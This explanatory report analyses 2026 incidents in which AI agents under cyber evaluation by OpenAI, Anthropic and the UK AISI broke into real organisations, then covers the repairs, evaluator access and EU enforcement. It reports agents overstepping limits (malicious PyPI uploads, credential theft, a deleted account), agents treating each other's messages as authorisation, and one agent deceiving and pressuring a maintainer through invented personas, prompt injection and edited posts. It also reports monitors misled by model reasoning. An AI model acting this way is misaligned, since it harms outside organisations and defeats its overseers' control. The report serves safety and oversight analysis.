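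Agents also treated each other's messages as permission. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and held back until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no more right to approve the attack than it did. Other agents refused, including one that described the activity in its reasoning as "clearly infrastructure hacking". A server that rejected the request would have been more dependable than the agents' judgement.

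### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It offers four pieces of evidence:

- Its classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym.
- In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in production could reduce agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.
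- The model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested.
- Its current monitors of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

The evidence about classifiers is weaker than it sounds. ExploitGym's tasks involve dangerous work, so a classifier that flags such work would flag an agent doing exactly what OpenAI had asked. Hugging Face met the same limitation when its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the staff, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines.

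The other three safeguards are more relevant because they could in principle distinguish the assigned attack from one on an outside company. But OpenAI tested them afterwards on an incident it already understood, and during the investigation it had improved its monitoring specifically to recognise this kind of behaviour. The monitors it had in early July might have done less well.

Someone would also have had to act on an alert. On 27 June OpenAI received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation, and let the run continue. A better monitor might have made the danger more obvious, but even if OpenAI's claim about detection is right, staff might not have stopped the agents.

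METR and Redwood Research did not check this claim. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the effectiveness of safeguards, the earlier incidents in training, and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues say only that the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

According to ExploitGym's creators, around 30 to 40% of its targets may be impossible to attack through the intended vulnerability. Agents given impossible tasks searched more widely for a way to cheat, which led many of them to the package server and the messages on it. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

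Removing the impossible tasks, or letting an agent report one without losing its score, might have prevented much of this behaviour. Neither change would have secured the environment against an agent that tried to cheat on a task it could solve.

### An ordinary failure or a new kind of risk?

Most of this incident involved familiar security problems that are not specific to AI: a shared credential, a server with too much network access, production secrets in a service that opens strangers' files, publicly exposed tokens and an alert that staff did not act on. Elastic, which sells software for detecting attacks, wrote that "the path was familiar" and that its existing rules looked for such behaviour. Dubach also considers it weak to explain the incident mainly by the model, because security, tools and identity all affect what an agent can do.

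The evidence from inside OpenAI partly supports this view. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent reached the internet only through the package server. If that server had not had internet access, the agent would at least have needed another route.

Those who disagree emphasise how hard the agents tried. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI had allowed some agents to reason for far longer than its products do, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, which a lone attacker could not have arranged.

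The agents also found previously unreported flaws. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory. He quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

The best way to combine the two views seems to be that borrowed authority explains what the agents could reach, and persistence explains why they found it so quickly. In early July, for example, OpenAI blocked the known flaw but left the server connected to the internet. That repair might have been enough against an attacker who gave up easily, but agents were back online the day after the evaluations resumed. If hundreds of agents can keep looking for the next flaw, it becomes much riskier to leave a program with authority it does not need.

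OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". This is hard to reconcile with the report's own history, in which agents had been leaving each other messages since May and the benchmark had a large supply of apparently impossible tasks. The incident was unusual mainly in how far the agents got.

Schneier compares the incident with the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Both involved flaws that people had known about or could have contained earlier. But the worm used methods Morris had built into it, so closing its four routes would have stopped it. OpenAI's agents worked out new methods as they went, and they continued after a known route was closed.

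### The repairs

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked new ones the next day. It also removed the package server from its research sandboxes. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. In August its largest planned training run for a frontier model was still on hold.

Under the new rules, high-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system. This addresses the earlier mistake, in which the restriction covered the agents' own connections but not those of the package server they could use. Two independent sets of network controls now enforce the limits, so one compromised service should not be able to remove them.

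One exception is a service that gives some workloads controlled access to web content. OpenAI will have to watch it closely because it can also reach places the agents cannot. On 26 May, agents used an earlier version of this arrangement to write to Hugging Face with exposed tokens and set up a relay there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but it shows that agents can misuse such a service without the package server.

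OpenAI also now requires monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation. Serious alerts reach staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule would have made it much harder to let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI is building a system that can stop an evaluation if nobody responds.

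OpenAI is expanding training that rewards its models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. These changes could reduce the number of agents that look for a way out of the test environment, but the network restrictions are still needed for those that do.

The published plan is more specific about networks than about credentials. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in July, but the plan does not commit the company to giving each workload its own. Without separate credentials, investigators could again have trouble telling which agent used a service, even if the agents never reach the internet.

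Hugging Face closed the flaws in its preview service, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company says its alerts can now reach a responder within minutes on any day. The repairs it listed on 16 July do not include removing production credentials from the workers that open strangers' files. If the workers still have them, another flaw in the same service could expose the credentials again.

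## Misconfigured tests and access for outside evaluators, 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

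These models were working in an evaluation environment built by Irregular, an outside company that designs and helps run such tests. Anthropic told them in its instructions that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup and neither noticed, so none of the models had to escape from a sandbox.

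Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not detected anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, so evidence of them had been in Anthropic's records for about three months.

The count was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found nothing else as serious.

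### What the models did to outsiders

All four incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits.

| Model | How it left the exercise | What happened to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account |
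| Claude Mythos 5 | It uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, hoping the fictional company would install it | 15 outside systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours, and it searched nearby addresses | It broke into one company's application, downloaded files and left a remote-control script |
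| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | It became administrator of a stranger's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the worst of the first three for its victims, but found Mythos 5's behaviour the most worrying.

Two of the four models searched elsewhere after losing their targets. The early Opus 4.6 first tried to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration had broken the command for doing so. It tried seven more times. When Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working way to stop and a promise of no penalty, the model stopped every time within four turns of losing its target. A reliable way to stop might have prevented both incidents, even with the internet connection open.

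### The exposed debug page

The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application using basic techniques, including reading credentials from a debug page that the company had left open to the internet. It also used SQL injection, and Anthropic does not say how much each technique contributed.

A debug page shows developers the state of a running program. This can include its settings, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Anthropic has not named the company or described the page, so it is unclear whether somebody switched it on by mistake or meant only colleagues to see it.

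The first request came from an agent with no connection to the company. The application used its own access to put its credentials on the debug page, then showed them to the agent without identifying it. When the agent presented those credentials, the company's systems treated it as their owner. Requiring a login for the debug page would have stopped the first request, as a password would have for sendmail's debug option. After the exposure, the company also has to replace any credentials that a visitor copied.

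The model had not singled this company out. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then assumed that the machines near its lost target were exercises set for other competitors. An agent that can try thousands of addresses will find an exposed page even if it has no reason to look for it.

Eventually the model saw the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack.

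### Three models and three reactions

The first three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The research model, the newest, was the only one that stopped.

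In July, Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against treating the incidents as a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and evidence, and two appeared in only one run each. Any of the differences could be due to chance.

Anthropic's later tests showed that the warning was justified. It restarted the research model from the moment it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. If every further stretch of ten actions offered an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

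$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{10} \approx 43\%.$$

Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. A model that has justified continuing once may do so again for the same reason, and could then continue indefinitely.

Anthropic also tested its models in a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the older Opus 4.7 did so in only 22%, so newer models were not consistently safer. The exact rates mean little, because the program running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Also, when the models concluded that they were in a simulation, they were right.

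### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a related incident on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that the testers had deliberately given internet access.

AISI had asked the agents to solve a challenge in a cyber range, a simulated network in which they might have to find a protected piece of data. It was comparing a new range with an existing one, and did 122 runs across seven models. The agents could use the open internet to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers against cyber misuse. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

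In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent could not add the code itself, so it sought approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project. It researched the maintainers and used several invented people to pressure one maintainer. When somebody questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

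By doing this, the agent tried to use a person's authority. It also used prompt injection, leaving instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and follow them. An agent left accounts and directions on GitHub, which hosts the project, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them.

AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the evaluation. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

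AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Willison held the testers responsible, writing that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies".

### An operational failure, or a fault in the models?

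Anthropic's first explanation of its own case was similar to Willison's reading of the AISI case. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools during a test, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models had kept to their assigned task but held a false belief that Anthropic's instructions had encouraged.

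By September, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was too quick to accept Claude's own account of what it believed. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, for about 1% of its actions, the model had clearly stated that the system was real.

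In another test, Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from the point where it was about to commit to its PyPI plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated place to upload it.

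Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but wrongly treated access to its site as permitted under the exercise, because the site was reachable and the name matched. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the model's activity against the site from about 69% of replays to 23%, nearly all of it reading. A direct prohibition in the model's instructions reduced the activity to zero.

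Outside experts disagreed about what to emphasise. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the damage possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that agents from several companies had taken routes their operators had not authorised. He suspects this is hard to fix, because it happened despite the companies' enormous financial incentives to prevent it.

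According to AISI, GitHub helped to clean up after the agents and confirmed that they had broken its terms. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators wondered about.

Mitchell's point explains why the attacks were possible, since Anthropic's incidents would not have happened in an environment that was actually cut off from the internet, whatever the models believed. But Hobbhahn's concern matters more for agents in ordinary use, because many of them need internet access for their tasks. Mythos 5 also behaved badly in AISI's tests, where nobody had left a connection open by accident.

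Anthropic's training of Mythos 5 connects the two explanations. The company trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

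### Why evaluators ask for so much access

Irregular and AISI both had models that Anthropic does not offer to ordinary customers in that form. Evaluators have good reasons to want such models, and often want internal information too, but each kind of access creates something worth stealing:

| Access | What evaluators can learn | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|
| A model without its usual safeguards | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | A key to a model that will help with attacks |
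| Logs and transcripts | What the model did, and the reasons it gave | Whatever the model read, possibly including other people's credentials |
| Internal documents and systems | Whether a company's evidence supports its public claims | An account inside the company |

Evaluators need the safeguards off for the same reason OpenAI needed them off in its ExploitGym tests. They also need transcripts to tell a deliberate attack from a mistake. Those transcripts can be as sensitive as the browser recordings stolen from Okta, because an agent that breaks into a company may record that company's secrets. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI attack but said in July that it could not release more without putting the affected organisations at risk.

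Internal access lets outsiders challenge a company's conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging the company's work. It found the evidence generally clear but was less confident in the alignment tests, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

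Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to get internal data through a connection it had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The stolen key worked only with public models, so the main loss was money. A key to a model without safeguards could have given the thieves help with further attacks.

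### Deep access or tight control?

The fourth Anthropic incident is a good argument for letting outsiders look closely. Anthropic missed it when searching its own records in July, and later found it because it had to prepare transcripts for METR. AISI also found attempts to deceive real people that Anthropic's pre-release testing had not predicted. A company that chooses what to test and publish can overlook such problems without meaning to hide them.

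The argument for restricting access is also strong. All four of Anthropic's incidents, and AISI's, took place in environments that the model's developer did not run. Each additional partner could misconfigure a network or lose a key. But OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's own environment, so these risks don't justify keeping all testing inside the companies.

Giving evaluators only the access each job requires would remove much of the conflict. Someone checking a risk report needs documents but no key to an unsafeguarded model. Measuring hacking skill does require that model, but the evaluator can do it without the company's internal files. As with AI agents, each credential could name the evaluator and the task, and expire when the work ends.

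Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the API key must stay outside the sandbox. A program outside could add the key to each request, so an agent searching the sandbox would not find it. That program would also have to be restricted to contacting the model, or it could fail as OpenAI's package server did.

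Partners also have to check before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed and the task is solvable. Anthropic now wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false. Tests that need the internet are still possible if Anthropic and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI has similarly decided that internet access must be justified each time, and is adding live monitoring.

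Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. In the debug-page case, however, the actions alone did not trigger the monitor, which caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote that it had harmed a real company. Evaluators therefore probably need to examine the actions both with and without the reasoning. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour.

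#### Who controls the access

An evaluator can have secure access and still depend on the companies it evaluates. According to Country News, AISI gets models from the major companies under voluntary agreements, so a company that dislikes its findings could offer less access next time. An evaluator in that position has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

The terms of an investigation can reduce this problem. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs, but both sides must agree to an extension. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated publicly that the companies' redactions had hidden nothing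 important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. Readers can then learn whether the redacted information matters while the companies keep it confidential.

A regulator with legal powers depends less on companies' goodwill. According to Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models once the Commission's AI Office gained its full powers in August 2026.

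### The European Commission and the research exemption

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By 1 September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests can come before a formal investigation but do not commit the Commission to one.

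OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the Commission's requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarised a Euronews report that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. In speeches in October, Virkkunen said the Commission's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

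On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. If an investigation finds a violation, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

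The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers told reporters in October that it therefore doesn't cover testing. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption may protect the companies if the violation was running an unsafe test, but if it was failing to assess the risks of a model they also sell, the test could be evidence of that failure.

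The second reading seems easier to defend for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, than for the internal research models at either company. But most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's research model, so an argument limited to products would leave out much of what happened.

Companies turn off safeguards for these tests, so a broad exemption would lift the law just when a model may be most dangerous to outsiders. Under a narrow exemption, other companies may be less willing to search their own transcripts for break-ins if the search mainly produces evidence for a fine. Two of Anthropic's victims did not know that anyone had broken in until the company ran such a search and told them. The Commission could reduce that risk by lowering penalties for companies that disclose break-ins quickly, while still requiring companies to keep their tests contained.
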